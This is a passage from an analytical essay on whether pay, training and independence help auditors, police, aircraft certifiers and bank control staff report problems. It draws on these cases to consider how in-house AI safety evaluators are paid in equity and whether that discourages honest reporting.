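Auditors recorded 0.6 fewer violations (8%) when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, a difference about as large as the increase expected from four extra training courses. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 0.3 fewer, equivalent to about two courses. If these relationships are causal, a brand could improve audits as much by paying for them itself as through several rounds of training. Short and colleagues did not report whether the courses helped as much when the factory paid.

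### Skill without independence

Internal auditors check their own employer's controls and accounts, so they are closer to the people they assess. In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 189 of the largest American companies about the 2009 financial year. They treated competence as the ability to prevent or detect misstatements in the accounts, and independence as the inclination to report them to the board's audit committee or the external auditor.

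Abbott and colleagues found better financial reporting only where the department was both competent and independent, and concluded that effective monitoring needs both.

Better pay and better training may each help little without the other. If auditors report only a small share of the problems they find, better training adds few reported problems, and a survey of 189 companies could easily miss a gain that small.

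The study also does not separate training from pay, because it measured competence by the average hourly rate of the resources in the department's budget. A department could have a high rate because its staff were well trained, because it paid above the market, or because it hired expensive consultants. The result is therefore as much a warning about higher pay as about training. It is also a correlation from one year, and good management may explain why a company has independent auditors, skilled auditors and sound accounts.

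Ege (2013) found that management misconduct was less likely at companies with better internal audit departments, after controlling for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. Companies whose misconduct had come to light then improved their departments by making them more competent. Executives probably find more competent auditors easier to accept than auditors who can go over their heads, but the added competence may achieve little if auditors still can't report freely.

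### Training and other reforms in the Rajasthan police

*Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) assigned training at random, which neither audit study did, and tested it alongside reforms that depended on local managers. The experiment covered 162 police stations serving almost 8 million people.

A three-day course taught 1,541 police of all ranks "soft skills" such as communication and mediation. A six-day course taught 292 investigating officers better investigation methods, including scientific techniques. The researchers randomly set the share of each station's staff chosen for training at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

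Training all of a police station's staff, rather than none, raised the share of crime victims who were satisfied by 15–19 percentage points, from less than 30%. Training a quarter of the staff had almost no effect, while training half achieved about as much as training everyone. The estimates for each level of training are imprecise because the analysis covers only 571 victims, but it is plausible that a few trained staff can't change how a whole station treats people.

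The technical course was less successful. Retired senior officers graded investigators' case files and found no clear improvement. Training raised the fieldwork score by an estimated 0.15 points out of ten, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a gain much above half a point is unlikely.

Three other reforms limited the power of station chiefs. Police headquarters froze staff transfers, ordered chiefs to rotate duties and give everyone a regular day off, and arranged for local volunteers to sit in stations as observers. Headquarters had to approve transfers, and it cut them from 32% of staff to 21%. The reforms that chiefs had to run faded. At first, constables due regular days off had gone 21 days since their last one, compared with 29 days elsewhere, but by the fourth round of surprise visits there was no difference. Volunteers were present at a fifth of the first visits during their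 scheduled hours and at about 8% of later ones. On paper, the stations were complying almost fully, but surveyors noticed that the handwriting in the volunteers' visitor books was suspiciously consistent.

Training avoided this problem because headquarters could order constables to attend without relying on the chiefs, who complained about losing staff. Of the constables selected, 88% attended. A chief who has to approve days off every week has many chances to let the policy lapse, but he can't undo training his constables have already had. The final survey took place in autumn 2008, about 18 months after the first, so the experiment can't show whether the effects lasted for years.

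The chiefs also had very little to lose from politeness. They had more to lose from registering crimes, because headquarters judged stations by their crime figures and a chief looked better if his staff turned victims away. To test this, the researchers sent people to report invented petty crimes. Police agreed to register only about half of the complaints on the first visit. The estimated effect of training everyone at a station was a ten-point rise in the percentage of complaints registered, which was not distinguishable from no effect. Comparing each station with itself over time gave a larger and more certain estimate of 21 points, but that method effectively left out three districts.

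The fake victims' visits were themselves an effective reform. After each visit, the researchers told the police that it had been a test, and officers began discussing the visits. By the time a station had received five, it was registering about 75% of complaints. The researchers had said they would not pass the results to senior officers, so the possibility of a check seems to have changed conduct even without a penalty. Incentives could also work without the chiefs' help. In a later experiment, Banerjee and colleagues offered police in the reserve barracks a transfer to a desirable station if they performed well at drink-driving checkpoints, and their performance improved greatly.

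### An ethics course for traffic police in Ghana

Researchers can seldom observe both ethics training and what people do afterwards, as the accounting researcher Zachary Kowaleski explains in Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019). Harris, Borcan and colleagues did so, at least in part, in a trial of a two-day course for traffic police in the Accra region of Ghana, reported in *Proud to Belong* (2025). The officers belonged to the same national force that kept taking bribes after its pay doubled in 2010.

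The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts for the course. About half of the traffic officers in those districts took it in April and May 2019, selected by who was free under the duty roster. On the first day, officers discussed why they had joined the police and what an ideal officer would do. In one exercise, they had to respond to a supervisor who told them to let go an influential driver they suspected of carrying drugs. A week later, they set themselves goals, performed a group dance modelled on the Māori haka, and watched a documentary about how Brazil's highway police had changed a corrupt culture.

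The trainer, a former Brazilian police inspector, then sent them reminders on WhatsApp about once a month for six months. At a ceremony in December, the police gave certificates and lapel pins to everyone who had taken the course. Nobody was rewarded or punished for their later conduct.

Twenty months after the course, the researchers phoned the officers for a survey and a game. Each officer tossed a coin four times in private and received 10 cedis, a little less than an hour's pay, for each tail reported. Honest players would report three or four tails 31% of the time, but 61% of officers in the districts without the course reported that many. Trained officers were about 17 percentage points less likely to do so, which suggests that many of them still cheated, but fewer than among untrained officers.

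That estimate assumes that the roster was close to random, but trained officers were slightly younger and more junior than their untrained colleagues. Comparing all officers in the two sets of districts avoids this problem and gives a gap of 11 points. That is about what one would expect if only half the officers had taken the course, but it could be due to chance. The average number of reported tails did not clearly change. Trained officers scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on questions about their values and about relations with the public.

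For oversight, the more important result is that the course had no robust effect on officers' survey answers about whether they knew where to report misconduct, whether they had ever reported any, and how often they discussed it with colleagues. It also did not detectably change how closely senior officers monitored their juniors. Reporting a colleague could end an officer's friendships or career, a much larger risk than losing a few cedis at most by being honest about a coin toss.

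The course seems to have worked by reviving motives that officers already had. It improved the values scores of officers who said they had joined the police to serve people, but not those of other officers. This difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to think that hiring and training are not interchangeable.

### Why better conduct on the road didn't last

The researchers had planned to observe police stops, but the pandemic prevented it, so they used official records of traffic cases instead. An officer who takes a bribe usually doesn't file a case, so a rise in cases could mean less bribery, but it could also mean that officers were working more.

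In the first three months after the course, officers in the treated districts each filed about 0.26 more cases per month than expected from a comparison with the other districts. That is only one extra case every four months, but officers in the other districts had filed only 0.19 a month before the course. Convictions rose by a similar amount, and fines stayed higher for up to six months. After that, the researchers found no difference.

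These figures are less certain than the results of the game. Only 17 districts had records that separated treated from untreated areas, and only four of those districts were untreated. A few unusual months in one of the four could have changed the result a lot. After a correction for the small number of districts, the three-month gains fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

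Harris and colleagues offer three explanations for the fading. The first is that colleagues or superiors resisted. Every lower-ranked officer surveyed in the untreated districts was promoted in the roughly two years between the first and last interviews, while those in the treated districts were 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted. The course also seemed to have changed lower-ranked officers' attitudes the most. Their superiors may have passed them over because they had become inconvenient. However, the researchers had no records of reprimands, and the comparison was unplanned and included officers who had never taken the course.

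Officers may instead have needed reminders. The improvement coincided with the busiest period in the WhatsApp groups, and convictions and fines rose again in the second and third months after the December ceremony. But if officers had forgotten the course, the improvements in their attitudes and in their honesty in the game would probably have faded too, and both were still present after 20 months.

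The remaining possibility is that drivers in both groups of districts broke fewer traffic rules or offered fewer bribes after meeting stricter police, which would have left officers with less to do. The researchers consider this less likely because the police filed so few cases even at the peak.

Resistance from superiors and a lack of reminders could easily have reinforced each other. An officer who hears from fellow trainees every week may hold out against an unsympathetic sergeant for longer than one who feels alone. To separate their effects, a new trial could give some districts refresher courses and others a promotion system that local superiors don't control.

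The effect of training may also depend on what people believe about their peers. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment in which integrity training made Ukrainian law students less willing to help with bribes in a game, but only if they knew that most of their peers had been trained. This resembles the result in Rajasthan, where training a quarter of a station's staff achieved little. In Ghana, however, officers with more trained colleagues in their district did not clearly benefit more.

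### Ethics questions in a licensing exam

American investment advisers have to pass a qualifying exam, and in 2010 its designers shifted some of the coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change to study misconduct. Their sample included nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, and found that those who had passed the exam with more coverage of rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

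This study is especially useful here because it compares advisers at the same employer, who probably had much the same managers, pay scheme and supervision. It was not a randomised trial, though, and the advisers who passed the older exam had entered the profession earlier, so other differences between the two generations could explain part of the gap.

The researchers believe the exam changed what advisers considered acceptable, beyond teaching them specific rules. One of them, Andrew Sutherland, suggests in an MIT Sloan release that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. In the deterrence model, an evaluator who would feel worse about hiding a problem may report it even when doing so is riskier for her job than staying silent.

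But an adviser can avoid misconduct by not cheating a client, which needs nobody else's agreement, while an evaluator who finds a dangerous behaviour has to report it to managers who may not want to hear about it. The study is good evidence that ethics teaching can affect people's own conduct for years, and weaker evidence that it makes them confront anyone. It also suggests that cutting ethics from AI auditors' credentials to make room for technical material may lead to more misconduct.

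### Conduct that needs nobody's permission

Training had its most durable effects on things people could do by themselves. A constable can be polite, an officer can report a coin toss honestly and an adviser can leave a client's money alone without asking a superior. Factory auditors could record more violations because the brands had hired them to find violations. The effects were weaker, shorter-lived or less certain when the new conduct created a problem for colleagues or superiors, such as higher crime figures for a station or a complaint about a fellow officer.

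This pattern comes from a handful of studies that measured very different things, and it has other possible explanations. For example, politeness may be easier to teach than investigation or courage. Still, the pattern gives some idea of what training could do for AI evaluators if nothing else at the company changed.

A course in multilingual testing would probably keep helping an evaluator find problems like the Welsh malware, as long as her manager gives her the time and access to run the tests. An ethics course might make her less likely to convince herself that the malware is a minor translation issue. It is much less certain that she would keep describing it plainly after her manager had sent two such reports back for rewording. The police studies suggest that a developer should train at least half of a team together, repeat the course, and check afterwards whether reports match the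 test logs.

Skills training can put an evaluator's job at greater risk. Suppose that each honest report of a serious problem gives her a 2% chance of losing her job. If she finds five such problems a year and reports them all, she has about a 10% chance of losing her job that year. If a course helps her find ten and she still reports them all, the chance rises to about 18%. The training therefore gives her more reason to stop looking for problems.

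## Can pay and training work where managers punish bad news?

Boeing, the American aircraft maker, is an unusually well-documented case of how much power managers have over employees who bring them bad news. Some Boeing employees approve aircraft on the government's behalf. They have legal authority to refuse approval, but their employer loses money when they do.

### Certifiers on the company payroll

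The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets manufacturers do part of its work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing joined in 2009. More than 1,000 of its employees, known as unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA. Boeing pays their salaries, but according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, they are legally distinct from the company when doing this work and must act independently of it.

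Unit members have more authority than most AI evaluators. Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, so a unit member can hold up a delivery by withholding one. The scheme also requires relevant technical experience, but its weak point is independence.

That weakness drew attention after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Boeing's process and structure did not make unit members independent enough. In 2021 the FAA interviewed only 32 of the roughly 1,400 members, and 35% of those interviewed, or about 11 people, raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Aviación al Día, 2021).

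### The 2020 law and slower forms of punishment

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the Act, a Boeing supervisor who interferes with a unit member's certification work breaks the law and can personally face a civil penalty. Unit members must report interference to a company office that investigates and sends the results to the FAA. The Act also stopped manufacturers from approving their own choices of new unit members.

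The Act defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, or as other duties that conflict with certification work. The definition does not mention pay, promotion or layoffs. A supervisor clearly breaks the law if he threatens a unit member to get her signature, but he may not if he waits for the annual review and marks her down for poor teamwork. Rules against retaliation might still cover the low mark, though someone would have to prove why he gave it.

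In a similar dispute at Boeing, two engineers insisted in 2022 that the company redo its analysis of computer networks on the 777 and 787 to follow new FAA guidance, according to their union, SPEEA (2024). Managers objected to the cost and delay. The engineers won after nearly six months, with the FAA's support, but received identical negative evaluations at their next reviews. The union says their manager admitted marking them down at the request of the managers who had lost the argument. One engineer resigned, and the other filed an internal complaint. Boeing replied that the case met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation.

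Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing said it had zero tolerance for retaliation and that its investigators had found no evidence of it. Even the union said that the company acted on the problem the engineers found and reported; it said the retaliation came later. Colleagues who heard about that would have had a reason to argue less hard next time, and a higher salary for everyone would not have removed that reason.

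Complaints about pressure also took a long time to resolve. DOT OIG (2024) examined 34 allegations that Boeing had passed to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. An employee who complained could easily go through another annual review before anyone ruled on her case. Boeing had started notifying the FAA of allegations within a week, down from almost six months, but it still left out details that the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations. In August 2023, FAA managers asked to return final certification to Boeing without taking these allegations into account.

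The FAA acted more forcefully in a clearer case of interference. FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of failures in production quality. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the unit member had determined that it did not meet the standards. Pressure over one delivery is much easier to recognise as interference than a disappointing review months later.

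### What the expert panel found

The 2020 Act also called for an expert panel, which began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. The panel made 27 findings after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysing seven surveys and holding over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour.

Boeing had already separated the administration of unit members from its design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to give unit members neutral advice. The FAA panel concluded that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough ranking, which helps decide who loses work first when the company cuts back.

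Some unit members told the panel that their leaders had started treating them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked. The panel also mentions limited career growth, a penalty that trained police officers in Ghana may have suffered too. Some employees said they did not get an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

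The reorganisation was also incomplete. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. Elsewhere in the company, managers who decided raises and discipline could end up investigating safety reports from their own staff.

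Boeing tried both pay and training. It offered incentive pay to attract and keep unit members, but interviewees told the panel that experienced people were leaving and not being replaced. It ran training on interference, yet unit members could still be punished for unwelcome decisions. Boeing counted how many people finished its wider safety courses but did not measure what they had learned. The pay and training may have done some good, since more people might have left or kept quiet without them, but Boeing gave the panel no figures that would show whether they did.

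Executives had little direct financial reason to welcome bad news about safety. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022. FAA staff also described cases in which FAA managers agreed with Boeing to overrule a unit member's refusal and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either the member or the team.

The panel relied mostly on interviews and on surveys by Boeing and two unions. These are good evidence that managers could retaliate and that some employees feared it, but they can't show how often managers retaliated. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

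### Changes at Boeing and the FAA by 2026

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee heard that the FAA also gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, instead of the six months the panel had suggested.

Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes the main changes. Unit members now report to engineering leaders with long experience in certification and safety. The ombudsperson reports twice a year to a committee of the board. When someone files an internal safety report, it no longer goes to their direct manager, and they can follow the progress of the case.

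Boeing has also paid an outside company to survey its unit members. The share who said they had experienced interference fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. About 600 people answered in 2024, so 8.9% is about 54 people. Boeing gives no percentage for 2025 but reports a statistically significant improvement since 2022.

More than 99% of unit members in the 2024 survey knew how to report interference or where to find out, so a course on reporting procedures would have taught them almost nothing new. Fear of retaliation for reporting is a separate problem. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023* (2023) reports that 24.1% were concerned about it in the 2022 survey.

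The fall in interference is encouraging, but better protection may not explain all of it. FAA managers told the inspector general that unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection before delivery. The FAA took over that inspection from Boeing for the 737 in 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. If the first survey, in May 2022, asked about the previous year, it covered months when unit members still had authority over 787 certificates, which the 2023 and 2024 surveys did not. A third of the people invited in 2024 didn't answer, and those who distrusted the company may have been the least willing to respond. Someone who got a disappointing raise months after a dispute might not call it interference.

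The FAA protected its inspectors at very little cost by making Boeing schedule inspections in advance. DOT OIG explains that when unit members did the final inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time, which might leave them too little time to check it before the delivery date. An AI developer could similarly guarantee its evaluators a minimum testing period before each launch.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of this work, and the two issued certificates in alternating weeks. If pressure had made unit members overlook defects, the quality findings in Boeing's weeks should have differed from those in the FAA's weeks. After eight months the FAA reported that the findings were comparable, and it returned all of the work to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

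The comparison is valuable because it measures certification results, while the surveys only record people's experiences. But the FAA's announcement gives no numbers, and everyone involved knew that Boeing's authority depended on the outcome, so managers had a strong reason not to interfere with unit members during those months. They may have less reason now. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence about approvals of new designs, where a dispute over assumptions can last for months.

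The regulator has kept some control over Boeing by renewing its authorisation for shorter periods. In 2022 it granted three years instead of the usual five and said it would review interference and independence before the next renewal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In 2025 it granted another three years after seeing improvements "in most areas", according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025).

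### How much power over pay is left?

Unit members' pay still depends on ordinary company reviews, and contract talks in 2026 did not clearly change that. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) describes a proposal that would tie raises more closely to performance ratings. The proposal also includes a clearer appeal process and a joint committee where members could raise safety issues without fear of reprisal. The summary lists no separate pay or layoff rules for unit members.

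In another offer, Boeing guaranteed every employee a raise of at least 4% in years when managers would have 6% to distribute, which limits how much a hostile manager can withhold. Someone earning $150,000 who got 4% instead of 6% three years in a row would end up about $9,900 a year behind. That loss is substantial but much smaller than losing the job, so Boeing's layoff ratings may be the more serious threat. The ratings sort employees into three groups, with 20% in the lowest, and the offer kept all three groups after employees objected to merging the top two. A poor rating after an honest report raises q, the risk of dismissal for honesty in the earlier pay model.

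If Boeing added $30,000 a year to each unit member's pay and the member's usual manager could reduce that supplement at the annual review, the manager would have more to threaten the member with. If a body outside the manager's control fixed the amount in advance, the same money could help Boeing recruit and keep skilled people without giving the manager more power.

### Pay rules for bank control functions

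Banks have tried to take that power away from the managers of the businesses under review. Their risk, compliance and internal audit departments, known as control functions, check the departments that earn money. In April 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, published principles on pay at large financial firms. It said that control staff should have independence and authority, and that firms should pay them independently of the business areas they oversee and in line with the importance of their role. Standards published that September added that pay should be high enough to attract qualified and experienced staff, and that firms should judge these staff mainly on the goals of their own function. European Union law later adopted similar rules and required banks' remuneration committees to directly oversee the pay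 of the most senior risk and compliance officers.

Suppose a compliance officer's bonus is 0.5% of the profit of the trading desk she checks. Blocking a trade that would earn $2 million would cost her $10,000. Under the 2009 principles, she would lose nothing directly, and the head of the desk would have no say in her bonus. She might still lose a little if her bonus depended partly on the whole bank's profit.

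Changing who formally sets pay doesn't stop managers from doing each other favours. In the Boeing dispute, the union complained that the engineers' own manager had lowered their ratings because other managers asked him to. A bank's head of compliance could do the same for an influential trader. The rule works only if the person who sets the pay has a reason to refuse such requests.

Chief internal auditors often have a further safeguard, which is that the board approves their appointment, removal and pay. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, suggested this in its 2017 standards, and in practice the board's audit committee often does it. A finance director who dislikes an audit then can't cut the chief auditor's pay on his own, although the committee may still ask for his opinion. This protection doesn't automatically extend to junior auditors, whose raises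 usually depend on the chief auditor. An AI developer with an internal audit department could copy the arrangement cheaply, but it would also need to protect the people who do the testing.

There is very little evidence on whether the finance rules changed conduct. Regulators' progress reports have mostly tracked whether countries and banks adopted the rules. No known study isolates the effect of paying control staff independently. Such a study would be difficult because large banks changed their pay rules at about the same time as they came under stricter capital requirements and closer supervision.

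Evidence from related studies is mixed. In the survey of American internal audit departments, competence seemed to help only alongside independence, which supports the reasoning behind the rules. But the Cleveland study detected no benefit from compulsory risk officers, and banks may also be able to comply with a pay rule on paper while control staff remain easy to ignore.

A better test would look at the decisions compliance staff make. If some banks had moved these staff to independent pay two years before others, researchers could check whether the staff began rejecting more trades or clients. They would also need to check whether the rejected cases were riskier, since an officer with nothing to lose by rejecting cases might reject too many.

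### Can a workplace make honest people dishonest?

Some people argue that a company's culture matters more than the character or pay of the people in it. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested a version of this claim in 2014 with 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked a randomly chosen group about their jobs and the rest about everyday life. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and could earn about $20 for each winning toss they reported. The Ghanaian police officers did a similar task for smaller sums.

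Employees who had answered questions about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected by chance. Those who had answered questions about work reported 58.2%. Similar questions did not make employees from other industries less honest.

Because the questions were assigned at random, the study is fairly good evidence that thinking about work increased cheating at this bank. The increase was modest, at about two-thirds of a coin toss per person, or $13. Employees who were thinking about other things seemed honest, so the study doesn't suggest that the bank had hired dishonest people. It is harder to establish that the bank's culture was responsible, because nobody changed the culture, and questions about a banking job might have made people think about money or about how the public expects bankers to behave.

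In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo published a repeat of the experiment with 1,282 people, including 768 bankers from the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Questions about work did not clearly make these bankers less honest. The study had six times as many bankers as the first, so an equally large effect should have been easier to detect. But the banks were in different countries, and each had to agree to a study of its employees' honesty. Banks with bad cultures might be more likely to refuse. Both results could be correct if cultures differ between banks, in which case neither reveals much about a particular AI developer.

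Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham (2018) studied real misconduct among American financial advisers. When two firms merge, only some of a firm's branches gain colleagues with a history of misconduct. Advisers who gained such a colleague were 37% more likely to commit misconduct themselves, which would be a rise from, say, 10 in every 1,000 advisers to about 14. The influence was stronger between colleagues with similar backgrounds.

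Unlike in the coin-toss experiments, the researchers measured conduct that harmed customers and observed what happened when the people in a workplace changed. They compared branches of the same merged firm, so head-office policy or the firm's general pay scheme is unlikely to explain the result. However, they did not assign colleagues at random, so something else about a branch could have changed in the merger. They also counted only misconduct that led to a customer complaint and a payment, which misses anything customers never noticed.

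A 37% increase is large, but most advisers with a bad new colleague still had no recorded misconduct, so it is too strong to say that culture overrides individuals. The finding also makes hiring more important, because one person's conduct can affect several others.

All of these studies concern people who cheat for their own gain. None measured whether people would give a manager bad news, but colleagues could plausibly influence that too. If two evaluators on a team regularly describe serious results as minor and their launches go ahead, a third who describes such results plainly may start to seem difficult to work with. A developer could test for this by moving evaluators between teams at random, then having a second reader compare their reports with the test logs. If evaluators softened their reports after joining a team that played down serious results, more individual training in test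 design or ethics would probably not be enough.

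## How are in-house AI safety staff paid, and how have they acted?

In-house evaluators at the leading AI developers earn far more than the auditors and police officers whom researchers have studied, and much of their pay comes in company shares. Another raise would probably matter less than changing the form of that pay or what an evaluator risks by upsetting her managers. Some safety staff have warned the public despite having a lot to lose, but their public conduct is weak evidence of what evaluators write in ordinary test reports.

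### Salaries and shares

Job listings give a fair idea of salaries. The highest OpenAI figure below comes from TechRadar's *Sam Altman wants to pay you $555,000 a year*, and the Anthropic ranges come from the job site Jobera.

| Post | Salary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 | TechRadar |
| OpenAI, researcher on self-improving AI | $380,000–500,000 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, researcher on frontier risk mitigations | $295,000–445,000 | OpenAI |
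| OpenAI, misalignment researcher | $295,000–445,000 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, preparedness threat modeller | $325,000 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team scientist | $320,000–850,000 | Jobera |
| Anthropic, interpretability scientist | $350,000–850,000 | Jobera |

The OpenAI posts all include equity as well. OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), listed in March, offers $295,000–445,000 plus "generous equity" and performance bonuses for eligible staff.

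A senior machine-learning engineer at such a company earns about the same, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. An evaluator who lost her job could therefore earn a similar salary building models for a rival, so her pay premium would be small. If rivals wouldn't hire her because she had a reputation for delaying launches, she might have to leave the industry, and the premium could be several hundred thousand dollars a year.

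Many of these people probably earn more in shares than in salary. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Someone with that grant and a $370,000 salary, the middle of the most common range above, would receive 80% of her pay in shares. A few very large packages raise the average, so a typical evaluator may get much less.

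NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that Anthropic employees' options and stock awards were worth $232.5 billion when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, or nearly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. This total covers everything employees had accumulated, including unvested awards, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's annual figure.

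Anthropic does not disclose how much equity each employee holds, and outside estimates vary widely. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites one estimate that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Another estimate suggests about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most of its staff joined after the shares had become expensive. Neither company publishes separate figures for safety staff.

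High pay has not made safety jobs stable. At least three people had been OpenAI's head of preparedness before the company advertised the job at $555,000. The preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks from new models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

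### What a delayed launch could cost an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator earns $370,000 a year and holds $6 million of shares, which is four years of OpenAI's average grant. She finds a problem that would take a month to fix. If the delay pushed all the company's future profits back by a month, and investors discounted those profits at 15% a year, the shares would lose about 1.2% of their value. She would lose about $70,000, a little over two months' salary.

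That may be too high, because a late model doesn't delay everything else the company sells. It may also be too low, because customers who switch to a rival during that month might not come back. If the shares lost 5%, the delay would cost her $300,000.

Shares can also give her a reason to report the problem, because an accident that ruined the company's reputation would make them less valuable. If releasing the model without a fix carried a 5% chance of an accident that would cut the share price by 30%, she would expect to lose $90,000 by keeping quiet, more than the $70,000 cost of the delay.

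But she can't lose more than her shares are worth, however much harm the model does to other people. If there is a 1% chance that the model kills thousands of people and bankrupts the company, her expected loss from launching is $60,000, still less than the cost of the delay. The shares would push her towards launching, although almost anyone outside the company would want to wait.

Unvested shares may affect her more than changes in the share price. If half of her $6 million were unvested, dismissal would cost her $3 million. An honest report that carried a 5% risk of dismissal would cost her $150,000 on average, unless her next employer made up some of the loss.

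A new employer is least likely to replace the unvested shares an employee gives up by leaving when the share price has risen quickly. Anthropic bought back shares at $25.91 each in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It listed at $83 a share in November, so an unvested award worth $1 million at the April price was then worth $3.2 million. An employee who gave up that award for $1 million of a rival's shares would be $2.2 million worse off.

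Selling the shares only partly solves the problem. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. Most of its stock awards also vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

### Should evaluators be paid in cash?

The argument for paying safety staff in cash rather than equity is that people responsible for reporting safety problems shouldn't lose a lot of money by doing so. The best related evidence supports this. Among lawyers hired into companies' executive teams, those with stronger equity incentives did worse at monitoring. Nobody has tested whether changing equity incentives affects how well AI evaluators do their jobs.

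One objection is that equity makes a warning more credible, because managers may take an evaluator more seriously if her warning costs her as much as it costs them. But equity also makes her less likely to warn them. If it cut the chance of a warning from 80% to 50%, managers would have to become 1.6 times as likely to act on one to make up the difference. Managers also ought to judge a test result by the evidence and not by how much the evaluator has sacrificed, though defenders of equity can fairly reply that real managers do care about her sacrifice.

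They also argue that paying evaluators differently would make colleagues see them as outsiders. An engineer who owns shares may resent a delay less if the colleague who causes it owns shares too. This is plausible, but the same solidarity might lead an evaluator to describe a dangerous result more gently than she should.

Cash is also expensive for companies that lose money, but the cost is manageable if only evaluators receive it. Replacing $1.5 million of shares a year with cash for each of 100 evaluators would cost OpenAI $150 million a year. IBTimes UK puts the company's projected loss for 2026 at $14 billion, so the change would add about 1%.

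Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Researchers may move between safety work and building models, and would have to give up or regain shares each time. The executives who decide on launches also have the most shares. If they keep those shares, paying evaluators in cash might produce franker reports without making anyone more likely to act on them. Some people would therefore remove equity from all technical staff, which would be far more expensive. Others have suggested shares that pay out only if AI proves safe and hugely beneficial, but somebody would have to judge when that had happened.

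Cash seems better than equity for the small group that tests models and advises on launches, because it removes their stake in the share price at a modest cost. But they could still be dismissed, and $1.5 million a year in cash is also a lot to lose. Developers would need to keep managers from controlling the pay of the evaluators they supervise, as the finance rules try to do for banks' control functions.

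### When leaving could cost vested shares

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise, if they wanted to keep equity that had already vested. For many of them, this equity was most of what they had earned. The practice became public in May 2024 after a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and described the terms to a journalist.

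OpenAI then dropped the requirement, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from their promises. Former staff can normally speak more freely than current staff, partly because the company can no longer fire them. The agreements had taken away that freedom by putting their vested equity at risk.

### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees must stay for six before any shares vest. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

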